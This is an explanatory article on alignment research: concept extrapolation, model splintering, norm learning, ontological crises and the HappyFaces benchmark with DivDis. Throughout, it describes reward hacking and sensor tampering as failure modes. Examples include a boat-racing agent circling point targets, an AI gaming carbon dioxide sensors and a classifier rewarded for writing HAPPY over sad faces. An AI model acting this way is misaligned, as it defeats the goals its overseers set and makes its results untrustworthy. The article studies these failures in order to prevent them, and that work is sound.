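# Concept extrapolation and norm learning: how an AI might carry human concepts and norms into new situations

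## Why training data does not settle what a concept or a rule means

Concept extrapolation and norm learning are two research programmes in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with what people want. Both start from the problem that the examples from which a machine learns a word, a goal or a rule leave open what it means in situations the examples do not include. For example, according to *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), people before the twentieth century defined death as the stopping of the heart. The heartbeat was easy to check, and when it stopped, the other signs of death, permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain, came with it. As medicine advanced, a patient whose heart had stopped during surgery could be up and about the next day. Doctors changed the general definition to brain death and kept the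 term "clinical death" for the old sign. They will have to change the definition again if medicine learns to rebuild brains.

Suppose someone trained an AI on hospital records from 1900, each labelled "dead" or "alive" by a person. Several rules would reproduce every label, such as looking for a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness, or a decaying brain. More records from 1900 would not help choose between these rules, because the signs agree in every record. The training process will still settle on one, usually whichever is simplest to compute. In Franklin and colleagues' illustration, a police AI that equated death with a stopped heart would arrest heart transplant surgeons for the many "deaths" they cause. It would make this mistake even though every training record was labelled correctly and it had learned the labels perfectly.

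Researchers call a situation out of distribution when it differs systematically from the situations in the training data. In 1901, an ordinary heart attack would have been a new case of a familiar kind, while a transplant patient would have been out of distribution. Working systems also face this difficulty. Franklin and colleagues cite an image classifier that seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays, until researchers found that it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition. Because drains and collapsed lungs appeared together in the data, detecting the drain was enough to get the labels right. Such a classifier is of little use to doctors diagnosing patients who haven't yet been treated.

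Franklin and colleagues go further and claim that all human concepts outside mathematics refer to collections of correlated features. They offer little argument for this, though they point out that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying terms for novel situations and that dictionaries keep revising their entries. But the alignment problem arises as long as many of the words people would use to state a goal for an AI, such as "death", "harm" or "consent", refer to such collections, and this weaker claim is hard to dispute.

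### Learning what people want from what they do

The standard approach to giving a machine a goal is value learning, in which the AI infers what people want from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. It usually stores the result as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and then tries to make that number as large as possible. Designers could instead write the reward function by hand, but they tend to get it wrong. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points, and the system learned to circle the point-scoring targets without finishing the race. They regard such errors as largely unavoidable because no designer can foresee every circumstance that matters.

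One way around this is to have people judge samples of the machine's behaviour and fit a reward function to their judgments. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) treats it as the usual way of aligning recent models. Another way is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes how people act and infers a reward function, assuming that their behaviour roughly maximises it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for this in 2000.

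For example, a household robot that will take over the washing-up might spend a month watching the resident put the plates in the dishwasher and wash six crystal glasses by hand.

1. The robot's designers choose the features in which it describes each option. Here they choose two: the minutes of work, and the number of glasses that come out cloudy.
2. The robot records what the resident did and what she could have done. Washing a glass by hand takes her two minutes and leaves it clear. The machine takes none of her time and clouds it.
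3. The robot searches for a reward function under which her actual choices score best. If each minute of work counts as minus one, a cloudy glass must count as worse than minus two, or she would have used the machine. Plates come out well either way, so for them the machine wins.
4. The robot adopts this reward function and, in each new situation, picks the action with the highest total.

After the month of watching, the robot still cannot tell whether a cloudy glass counts as minus three or minus three hundred, and the two values imply opposite choices when saving a glass would take an hour. This is a shortage of data, which more varied observations would fix. The choice of features causes a worse problem. The glasses are fragile, and they are also the only things in the kitchen that the resident inherited from her grandmother, so "protect fragile glass" and "protect grandmother's things"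 predict the same choices however long the robot watches. If the designers never listed inheritance among the features, the robot cannot even represent the second candidate.

The first of two relevant assumptions behind inverse reinforcement learning is that there is a reward function to find. If the resident washes the glasses by hand because her family has always done so, or because her sister would comment if she didn't, her choices do not reveal a stable ranking of her own. The assumption matters little when the task is narrow and an approximate fit will do. It matters much more for what Rohin Shah's essay sequence *Value Learning* calls ambitious value learning, which aims to give the AI the correct utility function (a complete ranking of outcomes, expressed in numbers). Stuart Armstrong, the mathematician behind concept extrapolation, doubts that people have one. In a podcast interview,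 AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), he described human values as pieces of preference, formed in different real and imagined environments, that contradict one another as soon as anyone tries to formalise them.

The second assumption is that the features keep the meaning they had in training. Suppose the robot's camera judges whether a glass is cloudy. In training, the camera registered a clear glass exactly when the glass was clear. Once the robot discovers that dimming the kitchen light also produces a clear reading, it can get that reading from a cloudy glass, and its reward function depends on the reading rather than on whether the glass is clear.

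Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail out of distribution. In capability misgeneralisation, it becomes incompetent. For example, a robot moved to a strange kitchen drops the plates. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but pursues a proxy goal, an unintended goal that gave the same results as the intended one in training. A robot whose proxy goal was "protect fragile glass" would wash every old jam jar in the new kitchen by hand and put grandmother's wooden salad bowl in the dishwasher. Ngo and colleagues warn that, for a system that plans ahead, a more accurate model of the world should reduce the first kind of failure but can aggravate the second, because the system then plans more effectively towards the wrong goal.

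### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute before he and Rebecca Gorman founded Aligned AI. The company launched in February 2022 to pursue value extrapolation, according to EA Forum's *Aligned AI*. In September 2023 it claimed a breakthrough based on its results in a video game, CoinRun, as Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough in AI*. The primer that Armstrong and Gorman wrote with Franklin and Hal Ashton is the most compact statement of the programme's vocabulary and the source of the death example.

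Franklin and colleagues use "model splintering" for what happens when the correlated features behind a concept stop occurring together, so that the label no longer applies as well. A change in the world can cause this, as surgery did for "death", and so can a change in the machine's own model of the world, when it learns to distinguish two things it had treated as one. They present the idea as a variation on "out of distribution", a term that describes how new data relate to old data. Splintering refers instead to what happens to the concept. A car in a colour absent from the training images is unfamiliar data, but it is still clearly a car. Armstrong puts the repainted car at one end of a continuum and a change in the basic categories of physics at the other.

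Value splintering is the special case in which the broken concept was part of a goal, preference or reward function, so that the goal becomes invalid. In an example from Franklin and colleagues, an AI has the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, as measured by a network of sensors. The goal is sound as long as the AI can change the readings only by changing the air. If it finds a way to tamper with the sensors, it can lower the readings without reducing carbon dioxide, and its reward function will still reward it for doing so.

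The other two terms describe remedies. Concept extrapolation means applying a concept in the changed conditions while keeping as much of its original meaning as possible. Value extrapolation means doing the same for a value, a preference, a reward function or an agent's goal. A hospital that revises its definition of death for its records is extrapolating a concept. An AI instructed to prevent deaths would have to extrapolate a value, and a mistake would affect how it treated patients.

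A concept may have more than one correct extension to new situations. Armstrong told AXRP that some concepts have one clear extension. Energy, for instance, changed but remained recognisable in the move from Newton's physics to relativity. Temperature has at least two extensions. The everyday notion of a hot day leads equally to the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and to the neuroscience of how warmth feels. Nobody had to say which one "temperature" meant until the two were distinguished.

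Armstrong would count it as success if an AI could extend a notion such as human flourishing at least adequately to whatever strange futures the AI might bring about. It would have to do so without perfect training data, which nobody will ever have. Suppose an AI is trained on videos of happy people. The hypothesis that best fits its data is that it should produce more such videos. But a system with a good model of the world should also find the hypothesis that the videos show actual people, whose happiness is the goal. That hypothesis fits nearly as well, and far better than one about stock prices. If so, the right extrapolation is among the leading candidates, and a relatively small amount of further guidance could be enough to select it. Armstrong strongly believes this but says he has not proven it. He says no theory shows that extrapolation must work or that it must fail, so the question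 is mainly one for experiment. His example of people extrapolating successfully is the path from the declaration that "all men are created equal" to votes for women, which departed from what the declaration's writers had intended but still followed from what they wrote.

Armstrong (2022), in *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, called value extrapolation necessary for alignment and almost sufficient. There is a good case that it is necessary, because an AI's model of the world improves as it becomes more capable, and a goal that its designers stated in terms of the old model has to be adapted to the new one. The claim that it is almost sufficient depends on somebody having a method that works, and a commenter on the post complained that Armstrong had conveyed excitement about a new development without explaining what it was.

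Unlike standard value learning, concept extrapolation treats it as normal for learned features to break down, and its main task is to extend a goal beyond the point where they do.

### Norm learning

The second programme comes from law and economics. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a professor of law and economics, proposed it in 2018. They compared reward functions to contracts, which also fail to cover every contingency. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that her contract does not mention, because she knows what other people will do if she breaks it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines that could draw on the same knowledge, which they called "a distinct research program" from learning human preferences.

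The outside source consists of norms, the rules by which a community classes behaviour as acceptable or not and which its members enforce. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes their sanctions as mostly quiet, such as silence, avoidance, a show of disapproval or exclusion. Many norms, such as dress codes and greeting rituals, have no direct effect on anyone's welfare, and the literature calls these silly rules. Because norms are so numerous and differ so much between groups and over time, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought building a particular community's norms into a machine was as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They wanted the machine to be able to discover the norms itself.

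In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), a research agenda from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Rakshit Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell call this skill normative competence. They define it as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly. The goal is an AI that can enter an unfamiliar community, work out from interaction which rules its members enforce, follow them, and notice when they change. The programme's early work was largely argument and simulation, and tests on language models are recent. Wynn and colleagues present their tests as the first to measure normative competence in such models. The newest environment, *NormGym* (2026), places a newcomer with its own task in a community whose norm it must infer.

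In standard value learning, the machine infers the reward function behind a person's choices, while in norm learning it infers the rules that a group enforces.

A sanction gives the robot a kind of evidence that watching the resident wash up did not. *NormGym* explains that when people comply with a norm, their behaviour narrows the range of candidate rules. A sanction is direct evidence of what the community forbids, but it seldom identifies the rule. If the robot loads a crystal glass into the dishwasher in front of dinner guests and the room falls silent, the silence fits a rule against putting crystal in the dishwasher, a rule against putting heirlooms in it, and a rule against running it during dinner.

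Even when the robot has identified a norm correctly, the concepts in it can splinter. For example, surgeons have long worked under a rule against taking the heart from a living patient. When doctors began to define death by the loss of brain function instead of heartbeat, they changed which operations the rule forbids, but its wording stayed the same.

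## A formal account of how concepts come apart

In 2020 Armstrong proposed a mathematical description of splintering, which would let a machine check whether a change in its model of the world had broken one of its goals. The description had to fit almost any kind of model, since an AI might replace Newton's physics with relativity, or a crude picture of human happiness with a better one. Anyone who knows some facts can use a physical theory, causal diagram or learned predictor to work out others, at least with some probability, and Armstrong built the description on this shared feature.

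### Models and refinements

He writes a model as M = {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features, such as the temperature of a room or the momentum of a particle. An environment is a combination of values for those features, and E is the set of environments that the model covers. For Newton's mechanics, E excludes environments where objects move at close to the speed of light. Q gives the probability of some facts about an environment, conditional on others.

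For an ideal gas, F consists of pressure, volume, temperature and the amount of gas. E covers ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law, which gives any one of the four features from the other three. Armstrong makes Q conditional because many models give only conditional relationships. The gas law does not specify how common each pressure is, so it cannot give a gas's pressure from its volume alone.

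In *Technical model refinement formalism* (2020), a companion post, Armstrong adds that the names of the features have no meaning of their own. Formally, a temperature and a frequency of light are the same kind of object, because either can be any positive number. A feature counts as the temperature mostly because of how Q relates it to pressure, volume and the other features. If those relations break down, a goal about "temperature" loses much of its meaning.

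A refinement is a new model, M∗ = {F∗, E∗, Q∗}, that covers everything the old one covered and predicts at least as well, by some standard of accuracy and simplicity. Armstrong makes this exact with a map q from new environments to old ones. One or more new environments must map to each old one. Some new environments may correspond to nothing in the old model, and q is undefined for these. To compare the two models, one takes a question about old environments, finds all the new environments that map to them, and uses Q∗ to answer the question.

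The van der Waals equation refines the ideal gas law in this way. Suppose two one-litre bottles hold different gases at the same temperature, with the same number of molecules in each. The ideal gas model treats them as the same environment. The van der Waals model adds a feature, the volume the molecules take up. If they fill 2 per cent of one bottle and 4 per cent of the other, the correction for volume alone raises the predicted pressures by about 2 and 4 per cent. The map q drops this feature, so it maps both bottles to the same environment in the old model.

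An AI that has refined its model also needs a new version of its reward function. Armstrong calls a reward function R∗ on the new model a refactoring of the old reward R if

R∗(e∗) = R(q(e∗))

for every new environment e∗ that q maps to an old one. In other words, the new reward must agree with the old one wherever the old one applied. A reward for keeping a bottle at a certain pressure passes this test easily, because pressure is still a feature of the van der Waals model. But the equation puts no constraint on R∗ in environments that q leaves out, and that is where splintering occurs.

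### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong took his main example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment. A factory handles two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow. A person labels a batch of them by colour alone to train a sorting robot. The robot's model contains four features: red, smooth, cube and dark. Each is 1 if the object has it and 0 if it doesn't.

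The person had in mind the rule "count red things". The robot might have learned this one instead:

R = cube + 0.5 smooth + 0.5 dark − red

| Object | Red | Smooth | Cube | Dark | Count red things | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue, smooth, dark cube | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Red, furred, glowing egg | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

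Both rules give 1 for every rube and 0 for every blegg, so no number of ordinary rubes and bleggs can show which rule the robot has learned. The same is true of the infinitely many weightings of the four features whose weights add up to 1. The rules disagree badly on the blue cube and the red egg, because R has the wrong sign on colour. A robot trying to maximise R could double its score by painting the rubes blue.

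The wrong sign does no harm as long as the old correlations hold. Armstrong imagines that the robot sometimes sees only an object's colour. If the object is red, the robot can use Q to infer that it must also be a smooth, dark cube, and arrive at the correct score of 1. If a red object instead has the other three features only with probability p, and otherwise has none of them, its expected score under R is 2p − 1. This is 0.5 at p = 0.75 and zero, the score of a typical blegg, at p = 0.5. The robot's rule has not changed, but it worked only because of a regularity in the factory's supply, and it gets worse as that regularity weakens.

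New features do not always cause a problem. If the robot learns to distinguish red from reddish purple, but every reddish-purple object is still a smooth, dark cube, all the rival rules still agree on every object the robot could encounter. A reward splinters only when the features behind it vary separately in the new environments.

### Which rival rules count

Armstrong found it too sensitive to call a reward splintered whenever two of its refactorings differ somewhere. Suppose the factory holds a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one furry red cube. A count of red things includes that cube but a count of smooth things doesn't, so the reward has splintered by this definition, however unlikely the robot is to meet the cube.

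An ordinary rube causes the same problem. Suppose Rube 17 arrives after training. "Count red things" and "count red things except Rube 17" agree on every training object but disagree about Rube 17. Under the sensitive definition, the reward splinters when the factory receives another copy of an object the robot already knows, or even when a few seconds pass.

This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before it. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence supports both descriptions equally, but they give different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date.

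Armstrong therefore restricts the comparison to natural refactorings. A natural refactoring approximately matches the old reward wherever the old model applied, and it has a simple definition in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if two of its natural refactorings differ substantially in the new environments. "Except Rube 17" is excluded because its exception makes the definition less simple. "Count red things" and "count cubes" are both simple but treat blue cubes differently, so the reward splinters once blue cubes appear.

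In the companion post's slightly different wording, splintering happens when there is no unique natural refactoring, which also covers concepts with no natural successor at all. Armstrong gave an example on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. The ancient Greeks explained nature by elements such as air and fire, and he sees no real way to extend those concepts, as the Greeks used them, into modern physics. Some of their predictions still hold, such as that a rock thrown into a pond will sink.

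As Armstrong admits, this definition depends heavily on what "simple" and "approximately" mean. He suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with degrees of naturalness and degrees of splintering. But what counts as simple also depends on the features one starts with. In a language whose basic colour words are "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", "green" needs a complicated definition that includes a date. Armstrong gives a more practical example, in which it makes a big difference whether a new feature is the temperature or the distance from the standard temperature. A rule that treats unusual temperatures as special is shorter when stated in terms of that distance than in terms of the temperature itself. The formal account thus assumes that a person or a learning process has already chosen sensible features.

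Filan pressed Armstrong on this with a modern version of grue. The Bitcoin blockchain grows longer almost every day, so for any value there is another that matches it until the chain reaches a certain length and then reverses. Filan's wishes could be read as wanting a high bank balance, or as wanting a high balance until the chain reaches that length and a low one afterwards. No compromise between the two is possible after that point. Armstrong agreed that splintering in the loose sense happens constantly and that the number of possible extensions is huge and growing, but he denied that the number of acceptable ones grows with it. If Filan wanted the reversal, he would have left some trace, for example by talking about cashing out on that date. Without such a trace, Armstrong would ignore the reversal, just as scientists ignore the possibility that emeralds will turn out blue.

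This is a sensible default, but it needs a standard for which changes are relevant. People find it obvious that a longer blockchain doesn't matter to what they want from a bank account and that the end of consciousness would matter enormously. Armstrong acknowledged that this is a human judgment, and the formal definition gives a machine no way to acquire it. The natural extension also isn't always the right one. A commenter on his original post imagined that the factory's manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The robot should leave those two alone, but the definition rules out that kind of exception as unnatural. By Armstrong's standard, the robot could make the exception if it had evidence for it, such as the glass case, but then its model must include display cases and what people use them for.

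### Small steps can hide a large change

A refactoring of a refactoring is still a refactoring of the original reward. This is not always true of natural refactorings, and the reason affects how an AI should monitor itself.

Suppose every red object in training is a cube and every blue object is an egg, while in the outside world colour and shape are unrelated. The AI's model at first contains only colour, and its reward counts red objects. When the AI moves into the outside world, the only natural way to extend this reward is to keep counting red objects, because the model has no other feature to use. When the AI later adds shape to its model, there is again only one natural extension, because the reward already applies to red objects of every shape. If the AI had gone from the training model to the final model in one step, it would have had two natural candidates, counting red objects and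 counting cubes, and nothing in the training data to decide between them.

The AI settled on colour before it could represent the alternative, and each later step then looked harmless. Armstrong concludes that an AI should look for splintering by comparing its latest model directly with its model of the training environment, even if every change in between seemed safe.

Such a comparison could reveal differences that neither the robot nor the person who labelled the training batch had considered. Suppose the robot discovers that every rube in the batch contained palladium and every blegg vanadium, while many rubes outside it contain vanadium. By comparing its new model with the training environment, the robot can tell that it has left its training distribution.

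Armstrong applies the same test to a machine that might tamper with its own reward. A robot could represent "this object is red" and "my detector reports red" as separate features, which always agree in training. Once the robot's model includes situations in which they differ, its reward splinters into one version about the object and another about the detector, and the robot can recognise that it must choose between them. An AI would face the same choice with the carbon dioxide sensors in Franklin and colleagues' example. What the robot should do next depends partly on whether people themselves know how the value extends.

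Armstrong's formalism can also be applied to people's attempts to understand what a machine has learned. Someone might believe that an AI recognises pandas by the white hair on their bodies and the black hair on their arms. That person can check this interpretation against many training pictures, without using them to train the AI. If the AI later classifies a gibbon as a panda, its behaviour no longer matches the interpretation, which can serve as a warning. For this to work, the AI needs a way to compare the two descriptions, which the formalism does not supply.

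### Features that never varied

A reward learned from examples does not reflect features that all the examples share. When an AI learns to tell happy people from sad people, all its examples are human, so the labels give it no reason to avoid replacing the people with smiling humanoid robots.

Armstrong's remedy is to make the AI prefer situations whose background features resemble those in training. He scores each environment e by log Q(e), the logarithm of its probability under the training model. With natural logarithms, a one-in-a-hundred situation scores about −4.6 and a one-in-a-million situation about −13.8. A world of smiling robots would have a probability close to zero, so its penalty would be enormous. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so Armstrong suggests setting a lower limit.

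Armstrong proposes multiplying this penalty by the gap between the current task reward and the highest task reward seen in training. When the AI matches that highest reward, the gap is zero and the penalty disappears, however strange the situation is. If smiling robots score as high as the happiest people in the data, the formula does not penalize them. Adding a fixed multiple of log Q(e) to the task reward would avoid this. Armstrong presented his formula as only one of many possibilities, and the defect does not count against the general idea.

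His more serious worry is that the idea itself would almost certainly be too restrictive to use. If time is one of the features, every moment after training is unprecedented. If all the people in the training data share some characteristic, the AI will treat people without it as something to avoid.

One fix is to vary more of the background in the training data, such as by including robots as examples of what not to produce. Another is to tell the AI which features it may change. Its designers could let time run past the training period without penalty. For a medical AI trained on healthy people, they could specify that brain activity may occur without working digestion, and vice versa, so that the AI concentrates on the brain. Armstrong notes that each such permission also creates another way for the AI to go wrong.

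His example of a self-driving taxi shows why the permissions are hard to avoid. Suppose the AI learns from recordings of successful airport trips in which every passenger arrived alive and every car was yellow. A penalty for unfamiliar situations protects both features equally, because nothing in the recordings shows that the passengers' survival matters more than the cars' color. If the AI must preserve every feature, it can hardly improve on its examples, but if it may drop some, it needs to know which ones matter. Rewarding the AI for preserving features can therefore delay a disaster, but the AI still needs information about what people value.

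### From one imperfect model to the next

Much theoretical work on AI instead describes an ideal reasoner and then tries to approximate it. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which considers every possible computer program as an explanation of what it observes. Armstrong argues that this approach misses the moment when a goal breaks down.

When the evidence begins to favour quantum mechanics over classical physics, AIXI shifts its confidence from programs that imitate classical observations to programs that imitate quantum ones. It updates in the same way after every observation, so its procedure does not distinguish this change from any other. A system that should become cautious or consult a person when its concepts fail needs a way to detect the failure. An account of the change from one model to another can provide this, which is the strongest argument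 for Armstrong's approach.

He also doubts that morality has an ideal to approximate. Some philosophers hope to discover a true moral system and others hope to construct one, but neither group has a system that anyone could program. People instead start with rules of thumb that work in familiar cases, and revise them when new cases do not fit. "Honour", for example, has at various times included reputation, chastity, a code of conduct and readiness for vengeance. People in a strong honour culture would have thought of these as one thing. *Reward splintering for AI design* uses happiness as a similar example.

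Aiming at an ideal may also mean solving a harder problem than necessary. A sorting robot doesn't need a complete theory of what makes something a rube if people remove the odd objects before they reach it. If some get through, the robot only needs a way to handle those. An ideal that seems to include everything may still leave out the possibility that matters. For example, a theory that covers all computable worlds excludes a world in which physics allows something beyond computation.

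Armstrong accepts that someone can always redescribe the change afterwards as an ordinary update to an ideal model rich enough to have contained the missing feature from the start. He thinks this is misleading, because the practical difficulty was that the feature was missing and nobody had decided what to do about it.

Another commenter on the post raised a more technical objection. A classifier trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs may learn to decide by colour. If it is then shown white cats and black dogs, it is out of distribution and will make mistakes, but its model still has the same features (pixels and labels) and the same probabilities. The commenter concluded that outside changes can take a system out of distribution without splintering its model, because splintering is a change that a learning system makes to itself. Most neural networks have a fixed set of features,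 so on this view the formalism describes only a small part of the problem.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since ideas for handling one situation might work for the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because designers can guard against unfamiliar inputs by controlling the machine's surroundings or monitoring what it receives, but need a different kind of learning system to guard against dangerous changes of model. The commenter agreed that the available responses, such as switching the system off, are much the same once something has gone wrong. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what the AI could do for itself without being turned off.

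The companion post, which Armstrong did not cite in the exchange, answers this more fully. It lists several kinds of refinement. One, environment extension, keeps the features the same and enlarges E. Its own example is moving from a training environment to a wider test environment. In the case of the cats, the old E contains black cats and white dogs, and the new one contains cats and dogs of every colour. Labelling by colour and labelling by shape agree on the old pictures but disagree on the new ones, so the reward has splintered. This fits Armstrong's view that a repainted car and a revolution in physics lie on one continuum.

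The answer works as a definition, but much of the practical objection remains. An analyst can write down the classifier's old E, but an ordinary classifier stores no such description of the pictures it learned from, and it will label a white cat "dog" without flagging a problem. To use the formalism, a machine must keep some record of the conditions in which its reward was reliable and compare new inputs with that record. Armstrong's definition does not explain how to build such a machine, which requires an algorithm that finds the rival readings. He and his colleagues later tried to develop one for images.

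The same commenter recommended avoiding the problem by defining rewards only in terms of sensor readings and motor commands, which remain in the model however much the rest of it changes. But as in the carbon dioxide example, this gives the machine a reason to tamper with its sensors.

### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) rejected that solution for the same reason nine years before Armstrong's post. An ontology here is the set of states or things an agent uses to model its environment. De Blanc wrote that an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces its ontology and its goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a fact about moving atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, which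 has no clearly defined atoms among its basic elements, it must translate its goal before it can plan.

De Blanc's basic method has the same form as Armstrong's. If U assigns a utility to each state of the old ontology, and a function φ maps new states to old ones, the agent can evaluate a new state by translating it with φ and applying U. But his φ is probabilistic, so a new state may correspond partly to one old state and partly to another. He also gave a procedure for finding φ, whereas Armstrong takes the map q as given.

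The procedure applies to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. The agent acts, the state changes with certain probabilities, and the agent receives an observation. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model to the old and a second map back again, such that each model can stand in for the other:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old one.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate the prediction back.
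3. Measure how far this differs from the new model's own prediction. De Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.
4. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare what each model predicts the agent will observe.
5. Adjust both maps to make the total difference as small as possible.

He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. The middle position had no clear counterpart, and the procedure divided it almost equally between the second and third old positions, with probabilities of 0.503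 and 0.496. The translated goal gave a utility of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, which is what most people would expect.

De Blanc chose a goal that the change barely affects. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions. His map would then give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five positions and about 0.5 to the middle one. The agent would go to the fourth position, and nothing would alert it that "third from the left" and "second from the right" now refer to different positions. On Armstrong's account, those are two natural refactorings that disagree, which is a reason to stop and consider. De Blanc's method is much closer to something a programmer could run, but it always returns an answer, even when the agent should notice that there isn't one.

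De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He also suggested another formulation, in which an agent has a single model with utilities for only some of its states and must generalise to the others. This is close to the problem Armstrong later posed.

### Generalised models

Armstrong later recast his formalism in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the transformations between them. In *Generalised models as a category*, the objects are models and the transformations, called morphisms, are relations that specify which environments in one model are compatible with which in another. He requires that no set of environments be more probable than the set of environments it is related to in the other model. Intuitively, probability flows along the links between environments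 and none is lost.

The requirement works well when a new model only adds detail. Suppose the old model contains "a litre of gas" with probability 1, and the new one distinguishes a litre of nitrogen, with probability 0.8, from a litre of oxygen, with probability 0.2. If both are related to the old environment, their probabilities sum to 1 and match the old model. But most advances also correct mistakes. If an old model gives a coin a 0.5 chance of landing heads and a better one gives it 0.6, and heads corresponds to heads and tails to tails, the requirement fails because 0.6 is greater than 0.5. The formalism has no morphism for this simple correction unless one weakens the rules.

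Armstrong listed several weaknesses of his approach in a set of slides, *“Generalised” models*. He noted that most changes of model consist of a refinement followed by an improvement in the probabilities, but his category of generalised models did not yet include improvements. It also made little use of the features, although the theory of splintering depends on them. Transitions between models, which he had set out to clarify, were still not easy to understand. The category did handle changes in the range of environments well.

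*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models* (2022), written by a category theorist, reaches a similar verdict. Its main objection is that a relation can only state whether two environments are compatible, while the models use probabilities. Armstrong had tried several looser kinds of morphism for models that disagree, but in the critic's view none of them captured the changes that matter, and it was unclear what some of them represented. The paper proposes replacing the relation with a joint probability distribution over the features of both models, from which one could recover each model. This would bring Armstrong's account closer to de Blanc's probabilistic map. Mathematicians would first need to identify the right morphisms, but they might then be able to prove that certain ways of updating a model preserve a goal, or that certain others cannot.

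Armstrong himself told Filan that the formalism might be too general, because it is easy to construct toy examples in which extrapolation succeeds and others in which it fails. He had wanted to be sure that any change of ontology, however strange, could be described in a common framework, and he was satisfied that it could. He said experiments would have to determine whether the framework was useful for anything beyond organising one's thoughts.

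## An image classifier that must find two meanings in one label

Armstrong's formalism left open how a machine could find the competing interpretations of a goal. In 2022 his company, Aligned AI, turned this task into a test for image classifiers, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The test uses HappyFaces, a set of pictures that each show a face, smiling or not, with the word HAPPY or SAD written on it.

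In the labelled pictures, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries the word SAD, so the labels could refer to the expression or to the text. The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. Given both sets, an algorithm must produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for text, without being told which combination each unlabelled picture shows.

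An ordinary neural network would learn only one of the two, probably the text, which is more prominent. Aligned AI says either choice could be a mistake, because the person who labelled the pictures may have wanted an emotion detector or a text reader. An algorithm that has both classifiers can show that person a smiling face marked SAD and ask for the right label. The algorithm can then use the classifier that matches the answer to label every other picture in which the two conflict.

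Armstrong said on AXRP that the pictures were a toy model of wireheading, in which an AI tampers with its own reward signal. An AI rewarded for pictures labelled "happy" might learn to write HAPPY over unhappy faces.

In the benchmark, a picture is "cross type" if its text and expression conflict, and the mix rate is the proportion of cross-type pictures in the unlabelled set. Low mix rates make the task harder because the algorithm has fewer examples of this conflict. Aligned AI ultimately aimed for a method that could detect the ambiguity from a single picture, or even from one that the AI only predicts it will see.

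The final test uses equal numbers of all four combinations. A pair of classifiers that gets the two familiar combinations right and guesses on the others will be correct 75 per cent of the time, so only scores above 0.75 mean much. Aligned AI reported a score of 0.925 at a mix rate of 10 per cent. Its average over mix rates from 0 to 30 per cent, which it calls the normalised area under the curve, was 0.903. These results are 70 and 61 per cent of the way from 0.75 to a perfect 1. The company used its own method, which it had not yet published.

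### Training classifiers to disagree

Aligned AI compared its method with DivDis, an algorithm that Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed at Stanford University. Applied to HappyFaces, DivDis works as follows:

1. A single neural network turns each picture into a set of features. Two or more small classifiers, called heads, each use these features to predict a label.
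2. On the labelled pictures, the algorithm trains every head to give the correct label.
3. On the unlabelled pictures, it trains the heads to make their answers statistically independent, so that one head's answer gives no information about another's.
4. It also keeps each head's overall share of "happy" answers near an expected value. Otherwise a head could satisfy the third step by giving every unlabelled picture the same label.
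5. It finds the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, asks a person to label a few of them, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

The first four steps minimise one quantity, where fᵢ is the i-th head:

Σ L_label(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(fᵢ)

L_label measures a head's errors on the labelled pictures, and L_reg measures how far its share of "happy" answers is from the expected share. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms relative to the first. L_MI is the mutual information between two heads on the unlabelled pictures:

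L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) = D_KL( p(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ‖ p(ŷᵢ) p(ŷⱼ) )

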